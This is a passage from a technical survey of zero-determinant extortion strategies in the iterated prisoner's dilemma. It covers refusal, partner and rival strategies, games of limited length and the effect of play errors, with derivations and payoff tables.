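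The proof requires 2P < T + S < 2R, which the standard payoffs satisfy, since 2 < 5 < 6. Some prisoner's dilemmas violate this condition. With T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −3, for example, an agent that always defects would lose by cooperating a little, so it would keep defecting. *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (2021) finds that when the proof's conditions fail, an adapting agent may settle on strategies other than repeated cooperation.

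The proof also assumes that the agent knows exactly how each change would affect its payoff. A real agent has to estimate this from play. If an agent that always defects starts cooperating 1% of the time after mutual defection, it gains only about 0.012 points per round, which it could easily miss in a short match.

Some agents learn fast enough for an opponent to exploit their learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on matches of 100 rounds against randomly drawn memory-one strategies. The networks were not told whom they faced, but they learned to infer the opponent's strategy from the history and move towards the best reply within the match. The researchers then froze one of these networks and trained a new one against it, rewarding the new network only for its own payoff. The new network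 learned to extort the frozen one, which still adapted within each match and so could be steered into cooperating on unfair terms.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), agents that took their opponents' learning into account learned policies similar but not identical to ZD extortion. They sometimes rewarded cooperation with cooperation, which gave their opponents a reason to cooperate more.

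### Refusal and "theory of mind"

In psychology, having a theory of mind means attributing beliefs, wishes and intentions to others. Press and Dyson use the phrase more narrowly, to describe a player who believes that the opponent has a strategy and can change it in response to what the player does.

They argue that for a player of this kind, the match becomes an ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, both get nothing. An extortioner's χ is the proposal. The agent accepts by cooperating or refuses by defecting, and refusal leaves both players with 1 point per round.

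An agent can benefit from refusing to cooperate if its refusal might lead the extortioner to concede. Suppose 1,000 rounds remain, and the agent considers defecting for the next 100. It would lose 0.91 points per round compared with full cooperation, or about 91 in total. If the extortioner then switched to full cooperation, the agent would gain 1.09 points in each of the remaining 900 rounds, or about 982. Defecting therefore raises the agent's expected score if the chance of such a concession is above roughly 9%. While the agent defects, the extortioner also loses 2.73 points per round, three times the agent's loss.

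A refusal cannot change the behavior of an extortioner that has fixed its strategy and stopped paying attention. Dyson summed up this winning strategy as going to lunch. Press and Dyson recommend it against players without a theory of mind. Against players with one, they advise the extortioner to watch for signs of refusal and perhaps lower the extortion factor χ.

But an extortioner that follows this second piece of advice is no longer playing a ZD strategy. A commenter called Kindly made this objection under teageegeepea's 2012 post *"Extortionate" strategy beats tit-for-tat in iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* on the forum LessWrong. A player that reviews its results after 100 moves and then switches ZD strategies is playing a different strategy, with a memory of 100 moves. In Kindly's view, the extortion arguments hold only for a strategy chosen at the start and never changed, which leaves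 no room for bargaining.

Another commenter, Vaniver, pointed out that "strategy" can mean either the four probabilities a player is using now or the rule by which it changes them over time. This distinction answers part of Kindly's objection. Over a long stretch in which the extortioner keeps its probabilities fixed, the payoffs still stay close to the line. But the mathematics of ZD strategies doesn't determine which player concedes between stretches. That bargaining is part of a larger game, in which the extortioner has no proven advantage.

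Press thought that bargaining could end well. In the 2012 discussion, he described a treaty in which two players who understand ZD strategies each agree to fix the other's payoff at 3, the mutual cooperation level. A player that breaks the treaty cannot raise its own score, which the other player controls and may lower for a while as a penalty. The treaty again requires players that watch each other and change their strategies.

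### Can either side tell what the other is doing?

Press and Dyson tell the extortioner to look for evidence that its opponent is refusing, such as a failure to move towards outcomes that are better for both. This evidence is hard to interpret because different kinds of opponent can leave the same record. An extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection, so once both players defect in the same round, they keep defecting whether the opponent is a determined bargainer, tit-for-tat, Grim, always defect or a second extortioner.

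The extortioner could tell these opponents apart only by cooperating after a mutual defection, which its strategy rules out. Tit-for-tat would respond by cooperating in the next round, while Grim and always defect would keep defecting. Tit-for-tat shows that an agent can refuse extortion without a theory of mind, since it only copies the opponent's last move.

An agent that always cooperates also has difficulty telling a χ = 3 extortioner, which cooperates with it in 64% of rounds, from a player that cooperates at random 64% of the time, whatever the agent does. The best reply to the random player is to always defect, while the best reply to the extortioner is to always cooperate. The agent can find out which one it faces only by defecting now and then and checking whether the opponent cooperates less. In a related experiment with people, *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual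 cooperation payoff*, extortionate players who cooperated often enough obtained more cooperation when their partners could see their chosen probability of cooperating than when their partners saw only outcomes.

An agent may also refuse for reasons other than changing its opponent's mind. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) attributes people's refusal to cooperate fully with an extortioner to a concern for fairness. Press and Dyson's two types of player do not include an agent that wants something other than its own highest payoff.

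### When the extortioner is the one that adapts

Most of the early work held the extortioner fixed and let its opponent adapt. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, reversed the roles by looking for fixed "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner earns less whenever it raises χ and so does best by offering a fair split.

An agent that plays the generous ZD strategy (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4), for example, enforces 3 − y = 2(3 − x), while the extortioner enforces x − 1 = χ(y − 1). Together, these relations give the extortioner an average payoff of x = (4χ − 1)/(2χ − 1), which is 2.2 at χ = 3, 2.5 at χ = 1.5, and approaches 3 as χ falls towards 1. If the extortioner adapts and the agent doesn't, the extortioner will therefore lower χ to earn more.

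Chen and Fu also count win-stay lose-shift as unbending, but with the standard payoffs it gives an extortioner less incentive to be fair. For any χ above 1, the extortioner's average payoff is (8χ + 2)/(3χ + 2), which rises with χ from 2 towards 2.67. The extortioner would still earn more by cooperating fully, which pays 3. But if it changes χ in small steps, each step towards fairness lowers its payoff, at least until it reaches χ = 1 exactly.

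A fixed player can also change how a non-extortionate opponent plays. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) pairs unbending players with opponents that react only to the last move and adapt to raise their own payoff. Depending on the unbending strategy, the opponent learns to play like generous tit-for-tat or to cooperate fully.

If both sides adapt, their relative speed matters. *Partners or rivals?* (Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund, 2015) describes two populations that play each other, such as hosts and their symbionts. Extortion can emerge in the population that adapts more slowly, because slowness acts as a commitment. The faster population adapts as if the slower one were fixed and learns the best reply, which is to cooperate unconditionally.

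When both players learn at the same speed, the result depends on what they are trying to maximise. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) simulated pairs of learners in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating costs 1 point and gives the other player 2. Each learner repeatedly tried a slightly altered strategy, and a selfish learner kept the change if its own payoff rose. When two selfish learners met, only about 6% of 100,000 runs ended in mutual cooperation, and most ended in mutual defection.

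The researchers then replaced one of the selfish learners with a fair learner, which tries to raise the pair's total payoff when the two scores are close and to narrow the difference when they are not. Most runs ended in full cooperation, even though the other learner was still selfish. Starting from mutual defection, the fair learner begins to cooperate occasionally because this raises the total. Because it also tries to narrow score differences, its cooperation becomes conditional, and eventually the selfish learner earns most by cooperating too. The fair learner doesn't account for whether its opponent might change, so it has no theory of mind in Press and Dyson's sense, but it still usually steers the opponent to a fair outcome.

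Learners that extort can also push each other towards cooperation. Weis and colleagues took two networks that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. Each network's attempts to extort made the other more cooperative, and both ended up cooperating. Two fixed extortioners earn only 1 point each per round, but these networks did better because each still adapted to the other. When the researchers told networks in a mixed population whom they were facing, the networks no longer had to infer this during the match, and they ended up defecting against each other.

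### Partners and rivals

An agent that cannot know whether its opponent is fixed, watching or adapting may prefer a guarantee that holds in every case. A partner strategy guarantees that no opponent can average more than R against it, so an extortioner never gains by extorting it.

Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund call this a mild partner strategy and reserve the plain name for a stricter kind. If an opponent pushes a strict partner's payoff below R, the opponent's own payoff falls below R as well. Akin, who calls the strict kind "good", derives a simple test for memory-one strategies that start by cooperating and keep cooperating after mutual cooperation. With the standard payoffs, such a strategy is a strict partner if

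2p₃ < 3(1 − p₂) and p₄ < 1 − p₂.

If either condition holds only as an equality, the strategy is a mild partner. The one exception is the strategy that repeats its own last action, which is neither.

Tit-for-tat and Grim pass both tests. Generous tit-for-tat passes if it cooperates after a defection with probability q below 1/3. This limit comes from an opponent that defects after every round of mutual cooperation and cooperates after every other outcome. Against generous tit-for-tat, this opponent averages 8/(3 − q) points per round, which reaches R = 3 at q = 1/3. Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund prove that a cooperative memory-one strategy is a strict partner if both this opponent and one that always defects average less than R against it.

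Always cooperate fails the test because p₂ = 1. Tit-for-two-tats, a strategy with a longer memory that defects only after two defections in a row, also fails. An opponent that alternates between defecting and cooperating never triggers a defection and averages 4 points per round, while tit-for-two-tats averages 1.5. In *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018) describe both strategies as submissive, meaning that they never earn more than their opponent. Both still cooperate 100% of the time with their own copies, as partners do.

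Several partners earn the following payoffs against the χ = 3 extortioner.

| Partner strategy | Agent's payoff | Extortioner's payoff | Regret | Gain from extorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalizer set at 3: (1, 1/3, 1, 2/3) | 1.67 | 3.00 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1.45 | 2.36 | 0.45 | −0.64 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/4 | 1.44 | 2.33 | 0.46 | −0.67 |
| Generous ZD: (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4) | 1.40 | 2.20 | 0.51 | −0.80 |
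| Tit-for-tat | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | −2.00 |

The extortioner earns more than every partner in the table except tit-for-tat, but it would have done at least as well by cooperating. The equalizer, the kind of strategy that Press's treaty calls for, is only a mild partner, so the extortioner loses nothing by extorting it. Extorting the strict partners lowers the extortioner's own payoff.

An agent facing this fixed extortioner cannot both maximize its own score and deny the extortioner a profit. It earns the most by cooperating fully. If it instead holds the extortioner to 3 points, it earns 5/3, which is 0.24 less.

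The guarantee limits what an opponent can gain but not the harm it can do. Against win-stay lose-shift, a player that always defects averages exactly 3 points, the same as it would earn from mutual cooperation, while win-stay lose-shift averages only half a point.

A rival strategy instead ensures that the agent never earns less than its opponent. Always defect and all extortioners are rivals. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020) lists "unbeatable", "competitive" and "defensible" as other names for such strategies. If a match might end after any round, no strategy can be both a partner and a rival, because a partner must cooperate in the first round and a rival must defect. In an endless match the first round doesn't matter, and tit-for-tat is both.

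Tit-for-tat isn't the only strategy that is both a partner and a rival. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* reports a supercomputer search of strategies that remember three rounds and never randomise, and a tiny fraction of them were both. One of these, called CAPRI, is simple enough to describe in plain language. Against an extortioner, though, any rival gets the same score as tit-for-tat. The extortioner's line allows equal scores only at 1 point each, so a rival, which never falls behind its opponent, gets only the mutual defection payoff.

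## Extortion in games of limited or known length

Press and Dyson's linear relation holds exactly for average payoffs over an endless match, but real matches end. Three cases matter for extortion: each round is followed by another with the same known probability δ; the experimenter fixes the number of rounds, N, without telling the players; or both players know N from the start.

Roemheld (2013), in *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief Zero Determinant strategies in iterated 2x2 games*, treats the second case like the first because players who don't know when a game will end can never be sure they are in the last round. This is a reasonable way to think about their incentives. But a researcher who averages scores over exactly 30 rounds needs a different calculation, because the match always stops at the same point.

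### A random end

When the game ends at random, a player's average payoff is its expected total score divided by the expected number of rounds, 1/(1 − δ). An extortioner can still enforce an exact relation between the two players' averages, but it must account for its own first move.

Suppose X plays one match after another. After each round, the match continues with probability δ, and X cooperates with probability p₁, p₂, p₃ or p₄, depending on the outcome. With probability 1 − δ the match ends and X opens the next one, cooperating with probability p₀. The whole series is one endless game in which X's chance of cooperating after outcome i is δpᵢ + (1 − δ)p₀. X therefore enforces a line if these four mixtures meet the ordinary ZD condition:

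(δp₁ + (1 − δ)p₀ − 1, δp₂ + (1 − δ)p₀ − 1, δp₃ + (1 − δ)p₀, δp₄ + (1 − δ)p₀) = φ[α(3, 0, 5, 1) + β(3, 5, 0, 1) + γ(1, 1, 1, 1)].

Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund prove this with a discounted version of the short proof given earlier. They sum δc(t + 1) − c(t) over all rounds, weighting each round by the chance that the match reaches it, and every term cancels except the opening probability p₀.

For an extortioner, the right-hand side is zero after mutual defection, so δp₄ + (1 − δ)p₀ = 0. Neither term can be negative, so both p₄ and p₀ must be zero. A pure extortioner must therefore open with defection. Its other probabilities are those of the endless game divided by δ:

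p = [1 − 2φ(χ − 1), 1 − φ(4χ + 1), φ(χ + 4), 0]/δ.

Omitting this correction makes a large difference in short games. Press and Dyson designed their χ = 3 extortioner, (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), for an endless game. If it opens with defection in a game with δ = 0.9, which lasts ten rounds on average, it gains 5.8 points for every point gained by a full cooperator. Dividing its probabilities by 0.9 gives a strategy of about (0.94, 0.56, 0.30, 0), which cooperates a little more often and brings the factor back to 3.

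### How short the game can be

Dividing by δ can push a probability above 1, which limits how short the game can be. For χ = 3, p₁ is at most 1 only if φ ≥ (1 − δ)/4, and p₂ is at least 0 only if φ ≤ 1/13. Both can hold only if (1 − δ)/4 ≤ 1/13, which means δ ≥ 9/13. Keeping p₃ at most 1 requires only δ ≥ 7/11. At δ = 9/13, a game lasts 3.25 rounds on average.

The same threshold follows from the balance that X must keep at zero on average, which is X's gain minus three times Y's. This balance falls by 13 in a round where X cooperates and Y defects, but by only 4 when both cooperate. Y's choice must not affect the expected final balance, so X must be able to concede at least 13 points in total to a partner who keeps cooperating. X can concede 4 points per round over an expected 1/(1 − δ) rounds, so the game must last at least 13/4 rounds on average.

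Ichinose and Masuda (2018), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, reach the same result differently. They find the strategies that keep the payoffs on one line against both a player who always cooperates and one who always defects, then show that nearly all of these strategies also do so against every other opponent. With the standard payoffs, their smallest enforceable factor is the larger of (3 − δ)/(4δ − 2) and (4 − 2δ)/(3δ − 1). At δ = 9/13 these are 3 and 2.43, so the smallest factor is 3, as expected.

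Only one memory-one extortioner with χ = 3 exists at this threshold. It opens with defection, always cooperates after cc, cooperates with probability 7/9 after dc, and otherwise defects. Against a full cooperator, it averages 3.73 points per round and its partner averages 1.91, the same as in an endless match. A longer memory would not make this extortion possible in a shorter game, since Dimou and McAvoy derive the same minimum, 9/13, for strategies of any memory length.

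For a general factor, the threshold is δ ≥ (2χ + 3)/(4χ + 1).

| Extortion factor χ | Smallest δ | Average rounds at that δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.963 | 27 |
| 1.5 | 0.857 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.778 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.692 | 3.25 |
| 10 | 0.561 | 2.3 |

Mild extortion needs a longer game than harsh extortion. An extortioner with χ = 1.1 concedes only 0.2 points of balance in each round of mutual cooperation, so it takes many rounds to offset a single exploitation. Tit-for-tat, with χ = 1, concedes nothing in such rounds and can't enforce equal payoffs at any δ below 1. Against a player who always defects, it loses 5 points of balance in the first round and never recovers them.

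With the standard payoffs, no extortioner exists at δ = 1/2 or below. Grim can first sustain cooperation at δ = 1/2, so extortion becomes possible almost as soon as cooperation does. These thresholds change with the payoffs. In a donation game where a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the other player gains 2, extortion with χ = 3 requires a δ of at least 5/7, or 3.5 rounds on average, according to McAvoy and Hauert's formula.

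A player can enforce some lines even in a single round. A player who always cooperates keeps the payoffs on the line 2x + 3y = 15, because the only possible payoffs for the cooperator and the opponent are 3 and 3, or 0 and 5. Ichinose and Masuda prove that unconditional strategies like this one, which cooperate with the same probability in every round, are the only memory-one strategies besides ZD strategies that enforce a line. Unconditional strategies can't extort, because on their lines one player's payoff falls as the other's rises.

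### The opening move and the partner guarantee

An extortioner's first move has no effect on the average payoffs in an endless match, but in a short one it can change the kind of strategy the player is using. Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund give an example with the four probabilities (1, 1/8, 3/4, 0) and δ = 4/5, or five rounds on average. If X opens with defection, it enforces x − 1 = 2(y − 1), which is extortion with χ = 2. If it opens with cooperation and keeps the same four probabilities, it enforces 3 − x = 2(3 − y), which is generous. Opening with a coin toss puts the baseline κ halfway between, at 2. Classifying a player in a short game therefore requires knowing how it opens as well as how it reacts to each outcome.

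A random end also weakens some of the guarantees that partner strategies give. An opponent that defects once against tit-for-tat and then cooperates gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round, if there is one. This is unprofitable only if 3δ > 2, so Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund find that tit-for-tat is a strict partner only above δ = 2/3. Grim needs only δ > 1/2, and no memory-one strategy is a partner at a lower δ. With the standard payoffs, win-stay lose-shift loses the guarantee at any δ below 1. A player who always defects against it gets 5 points and 1 point in alternate rounds, starting with 5. At δ = 0.9 this averages 3.11 points per round, slightly more than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

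### A fixed number of rounds

If the match always lasts N rounds, X can only approximate the line. By Ueda's bound, the expected balance per round, X's gain minus χ times Y's, can then differ from zero by at most 1/(φN), whatever Y knows or believes about the length of the match. The bound follows from the sum in the short proof, which here becomes

φ × (expected total balance) = c(N + 1) − c(1),

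where c(1) and c(N + 1) are X's chances of cooperating in the first round and in the round after the last, had there been one.

The equation also shows that if X opens with defection, c(1) = 0 and the error can only favour X, while if X opens with cooperation, c(1) = 1 and the error can only favour Y. The table shows the effect for the extortioner with χ = 3 and φ = 1/26. Its two middle columns give the ratio of the players' expected gains against a full cooperator.

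| Rounds | Largest error per round | Ratio if X opens with defection | Ratio if X opens with cooperation | Standard deviation of the balance per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 6.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 30 | 0.87 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.026 | 3.02 | 2.99 | 0.32 |

Akata and colleagues had language models play ten-round matches. In a match of that length, the same extortioner would appear to have an extortion factor of 6.6 or 2.2, depending only on its first move.

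X could avoid this error against a full cooperator by cooperating in the first round with probability 7/11, its long-run cooperation rate against that partner, but this would put it behind against a player who always defects. No strategy can enforce the line exactly over a fixed number of rounds, because X cannot correct for what Y does in the last one. If X cooperates in that round with probability p, the expected balance changes by 7 − 11p if Y cooperates and by −13p if Y defects, and these differ by at least 7 points for any p. If the game ends at random, any round might be followed by another in which X can make the correction.

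### What a single match can show

The bound and the exact relation for games with a random end both apply to expected values. A single match also varies by chance, because the extortioner randomises. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of the balance when X opens with defection against a full cooperator. At 1,000 rounds, this standard deviation is about twelve times the largest systematic error.

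The ratio of the two gains varies even more, since Y's gain can be close to zero. Over 30 rounds, the observed factor is 11.6 if X cooperates one standard deviation less often than expected, and 2.0 if X cooperates one standard deviation more often. Over 1,000 rounds, the figures are 3.4 and 2.7. In about 31% of ten-round matches, the full cooperator earns less than it would from mutual defection, so its gain is negative and the ratio is meaningless as an extortion factor.

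Longer matches reduce both the random variation and the systematic error, whereas running many short matches reduces only the random variation. Averaging 100 ten-round matches lowers the standard deviation from 2.8 to 0.28, but the opening defection still puts the average balance 1.65 points in X's favour.

A larger scale φ also makes the payoffs approach the enforced relation faster, which is why Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015) call it the convergence factor in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*. Doubling φ to 1/13, the maximum for χ = 3, halves the largest error and cuts the random variation against a full cooperator by about 40%. The extortioner then defects every time its partner has just exploited it, instead of half the time.

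### When both players know the last round

An extortioner rewards its partner's cooperation by being more likely to cooperate in later rounds, so it can't reward cooperation in the last round. If the extortioner can also reconsider its strategy, backward induction, the reasoning from a known last round described earlier, removes the incentive to cooperate in every round.

The argument requires both players to reason this way. If the extortioner keeps to its fixed probabilities, the partner can find its best reply by working backward from the final round, and it will defect only in the last two rounds. The calculation for the χ = 3 extortioner with φ = 1/26 is as follows.

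In the last round, the partner earns 2 points more by defecting than by cooperating if the extortioner cooperates, and 1 point more if the extortioner defects. Cooperating in the second-to-last round loses the partner the same amounts, but makes the extortioner more likely to cooperate in the last round, when a defecting partner earns 4 points more if the extortioner cooperates. If the extortioner cooperates in the second-to-last round, the partner's cooperation raises the probability of last-round cooperation from 1/2 to 11/13. This gains the partner 1.38 points on average, less than the 2 points lost. If the extortioner defects, the probability rises from 0 to 7/26, which gains the partner 1.08 points on average, slightly more than the 1 point lost. The partner should therefore defect in the second-to-last round too, unless the previous round was mutual defection, after which the extortioner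 always defects. With three or more rounds left, the partner gains more than it loses by cooperating, whatever happened before.

A partner who defects in the last two rounds of a long match scores 2 points more in total than one who cooperates throughout, and the extortioner scores about 6.4 points less. A known end therefore weakens extortion only slightly when the extortioner's strategy is fixed. It eliminates extortion only if the players also expect each other to reason backwards from the end.

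### End-game defection can look like extortion

An opponent can also take advantage of a known last round without extorting anyone. Suppose it cooperates with tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth. It scores 32 points to tit-for-tat's 27, or 3.2 per round to 2.7. The ratio of their gains above P is 2.2/1.7, or about 1.3, so a researcher looking only at the scores might conclude that tit-for-tat had been mildly extorted. But this opponent is not using a zero-determinant strategy and has not influenced its partner's earlier choices. Any player who knows which round is last can do the same to an agent that still cooperates in that round.

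Extortion requires the partner to expect more rounds, because that expectation makes cooperating on bad terms worthwhile. End-game defection requires only that the partner cooperate in the last round, which it may do because it overlooks the end, doesn't know about it or doesn't care. A last-round defection produces a total gap of 5 points however long the match is, while the χ = 3 extortioner's lead over a full cooperator grows by about 1.8 points per round, reaching roughly 55 after 30 rounds.

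It isn't clear how closely people follow the logic of backward induction. *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments* (Normann and Wallace, 2004) compared a known end, an unknown end and two versions of a random end, and found no significant effect on cooperation rates. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2004) compared random endings with fixed-length games and found that the prospect of future rounds significantly reduced opportunistic behaviour. Dal Bó's sessions included many players so that people could gain experience over several games without their behaviour in one affecting the next. Experience may explain the difference, since people may have to learn to reason backwards from the end.

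Announcing the length of a match can therefore affect an agent's cooperation rate for reasons unrelated to extortion. An agent that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, which it has been told is the last, has a rate of 90%. In the middle of a long match, it might still respond to an extortioner exactly as an agent with a rate of 100% would.

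## Extortion when actions are sometimes misplayed

Players can make mistakes in a game of any length. An execution error changes a player's move, and both players see the result. In an observation error, one player misreads the other's move, so the two no longer agree on the history of the match. For example, if a tit-for-tat player misreads its partner's cooperation as defection, it retaliates, and the retaliation looks unprovoked to the partner.

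Hao, Rong and Zhou (2014), in *Extortion under Uncertainty*, proved that even rare observation errors make pure extortion impossible. A player can still enforce a linear relation between the two players' payoffs with a factor χ above 1, but the baseline κ must exceed the payoff for mutual defection. They call this "weak extortion". They focus on observation errors but note that the analysis extends easily to execution errors, for which the calculation is simpler.

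### Execution errors raise the baseline

If each move is misplayed with probability ε, a player who intends to cooperate with probability p actually cooperates with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)p, which lies between ε and 1 − ε. A pure extortioner must never cooperate after mutual defection, so it cannot exist if ε is above zero.

We can find the lines that X can still enforce by applying the ZD condition to X's actual chances of cooperating. The table shows the results for χ = 3 and ε = 0.1, the error rate Willis, Du and colleagues used in their noisy matches. At this error rate, every actual chance must lie between 0.1 and 0.9.

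| Outcome | Chance of cooperating that the line requires | Value at κ = 1.65, φ = 1/13 | Intended probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cc | 1 − 2φ(3 − κ) | 0.792 | 0.865 |
| cd | 1 − φ(15 − 2κ) | 0.100 | 0 |
| dc | φ(5 + 2κ) | 0.638 | 0.673 |
| dd | 2φ(κ − 1) | 0.100 | 0 |

The second and fourth rows determine the lowest possible baseline. X cooperates at least 10% of the time after dd, so 2φ(κ − 1) ≥ 0.1, and a low κ therefore requires a large φ. X also cooperates at least 10% of the time after cd, which limits φ because φ(15 − 2κ) ≤ 0.9. Both conditions can hold only if 1.8(κ − 1) ≥ 0.1(15 − 2κ), which gives κ ≥ 1.65. At κ = 1.65, φ is 1/13, and the other two cooperation probabilities are also within the limits.

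Part of this increase comes from accidental cooperation, since two players who always try to defect now average 1.29 points each instead of 1. The baseline is still 0.36 points higher than 1.29.

For a general extortion factor χ, the lowest baseline is 1 + ε(4χ + 1)/(χ − 1), if χ is at least (1 + ε)/(1 − 4ε). The highest baseline falls because X accidentally defects at least a fraction ε of the time after mutual cooperation.

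| Error rate ε | Baselines possible with χ = 3 | Smallest possible χ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 3 | any above 1 |
| 1% | 1.07 to 2.95 | 1.05 |
| 5% | 1.33 to 2.73 | 1.31 |
| 10% | 1.65 to 2.44 | 1.83 |

With an extortion factor of χ = 3, a player cannot enforce a line once the error rate ε exceeds 2/13, or about 15%. At 25%, extortion is impossible with any factor. The generous strategies with κ = 3 are impossible if there are any errors. Equalizers are still possible, but at ε = 0.1 they can only fix the partner's payoff at a value between 1.4 and 2.7, so Press's treaty, in which each player guarantees the other 3 points, is no longer possible.

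X also has to react strongly. At ε = 0.1 and χ = 3, the scale φ must be at least 1/20, which rules out the φ = 1/26 that Press and Dyson used. If their extortioner, (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), is used unchanged with 10% errors, it no longer enforces any line. A partner that always tries to cooperate then averages 1.77 points per round, and one that always tries to defect averages 1.70. The partner has little reason to cooperate, because full cooperation earns it only 0.07 points more than full defection, compared with 0.91 without errors.

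### A defector can now earn more than the extortioner

With the baseline at 1.65, the extortioner enforces x − 1.65 = 3(y − 1.65). If the partner earns less than 1.65, the extortioner falls three times as far below the baseline.

A partner that always tries to defect averages 1.51 points against this extortioner, 0.14 below the baseline. The extortioner averages 1.23, which is 0.42 below it. Without errors, an extortioner never earns less than its opponent, but here the defector earns more.

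The next table shows results for this and three other partners. The error-free figures are for the χ = 3 extortioner with the same scale (φ = 1/13), whose probabilities are (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0). The last column shows what X would earn at ε = 0.1 if it instead tried to cooperate in every round.

| Partner | Without errors: X, partner | With ε = 0.1: X, partner | X if it tried to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
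| Always cooperate | 3.73, 1.91 | 3.31, 2.20 | 2.89 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/4 | 2.39, 1.46 | 2.55, 1.95 | 2.70 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.94, 1.75 | 2.64 |
| Always defect | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.23, 1.51 | 0.41 |

All four partners earn more with errors than without. Against a full cooperator, errors reduce the extortioner's profit over mutual cooperation from 0.73 to 0.42. Measuring gains from P = 1, as one would without errors, would underestimate the extortion factor, because the two players' gains would be 2.31 and 1.20, a ratio of only 1.9.

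Tit-for-tat's result changes the most because mutual defection no longer lasts. Either player sometimes cooperates by accident, and the other may cooperate in response. Tit-for-tat cooperates in 34% of rounds and the extortioner in 30%, so both earn well over 1 point.

Tit-for-tat is also no longer guaranteed an equal score. With the standard payoffs, the player who cooperates less always leads by five times the difference between the two cooperation rates. At ε = 0.1, tit-for-tat's cooperation rate is 0.1 plus 0.8 times its opponent's. It therefore cooperates more, and earns less, than any opponent that cooperates less than half the time. It earns 0.20 points per round less than this extortioner.

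### When players misread each other

In Hao, Rong and Zhou's model, each player receives a private signal of whether the other cooperated or defected, and a given player's signal is wrong with probability η. A pure extortioner still has to avoid cooperating after mutual defection. But it must sometimes cooperate after exploiting a cooperator, or its partner would have no reason to cooperate. With probability η it mistakes a mutual defection for having exploited a cooperator, so it sometimes cooperates when it shouldn't.

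Mamiya, Miyagawa and Ichinose (2021), in *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors*, derived exact limits on the baseline. If the average payoffs for each pair of actions are still 5, 3, 1 and 0, their formula for an endless game becomes

1 + [η/(1 − 2η)] × [5/(χ − 1) + 1] ≤ κ ≤ 3 − [η/(1 − 2η)] × [5/(χ − 1) + 2].

At η = 0.1 and χ = 3, the baseline can range from 1.44 to 2.44. The lower limit is below the 1.65 for execution errors because a player who misreads its opponent can still choose its own actions exactly. The smallest possible extortion factor is 1.77.

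Errors also make extortion harder in short games. By Mamiya and colleagues' formula, extortion with χ = 3 requires games that average at least 3.25 rounds without errors and 6.6 rounds with 10% observation errors.

These models assume that the signal also determines the player's payoff, which may not suit every application. Under this assumption, a player who misreads a cooperator as a defector receives the lower score. With underlying payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and η = 0.1, mutual cooperation would average only 2.7 points. If a language model misread its transcript, however, its score would not change. The calculation above fits that case because it keeps the average payoffs at their standard values.

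Hao and colleagues also give the payoffs against a full cooperator. If Δ is the distance of the baseline above 1, then for χ = 3 the extortioner averages (41 − 4Δ)/11 and the cooperator (21 + 6Δ)/11. At the lowest baseline, Δ is 0.44 and the payoffs are 3.57 and 2.15. They warn that with enough noise the extortioner could earn less than its partner. This can happen when the partner rarely cooperates. At the same baseline, a partner that always defects averages 1.27 and the extortioner 0.93. It cannot happen against a full cooperator, because Δ would have to be above 2 and the baseline cannot exceed 3.

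*Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors* (Mamiya and Ichinose, 2019) proved that ZD strategies and unconditional ones are the only memory-one strategies that can enforce a line under observation errors, as in games without errors. It also found that tit-for-tat generally stops enforcing a line when there are errors, except with special payoffs. These are the payoffs of additive games, where R + P = T + S. In such a game, with T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5, a tit-for-tat player with η = 0.1 enforces a line with a factor of 1.74 instead of 1 and a baseline of 0.5. It beats an opponent who always cooperates because it sometimes punishes defections that never happened.

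These results cover the prisoner's dilemma. *Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Existence of Zero-Determinant Strategies* (2022) settles which repeated games allow ZD strategies when players see every action correctly, but leaves open the general case in which they don't.

### Forgiving errors makes extortion cheaper

Errors lower the score of an agent that punishes every defection. When two tit-for-tat players meet, a single error starts a run of retaliation that only another error can end. In the long run each cooperates half the time and averages 2.25 points, however small ε is. Two copies of generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgives a defection, cooperate 75% of the time and average 2.69 points when q = 1/4 and ε = 0.1.

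The same forgiveness reduces the extortioner's losses. At ε = 0.1, an extortioner earns 0.70 points per round less against tit-for-tat than it would by trying to cooperate, but only 0.15 less against generous tit-for-tat. Without errors, the loss against generous tit-for-tat would be 0.61. The extortioner starts to gain when q rises above about 0.36, compared with 0.45 without errors. An agent that becomes more forgiving to cope with errors therefore moves closer to this lower threshold.

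The agent can't forgive only accidental defections, because it sees the partner's move but not the intention behind it. After mutual cooperation, the χ = 3 extortioner defects 21% of the time, while a partner that always means to cooperate defects by mistake 10% of the time. If the agent starts out considering an extortioner and a tit-for-tat player equally likely, one such defection raises the odds of an extortioner to only about two to one.

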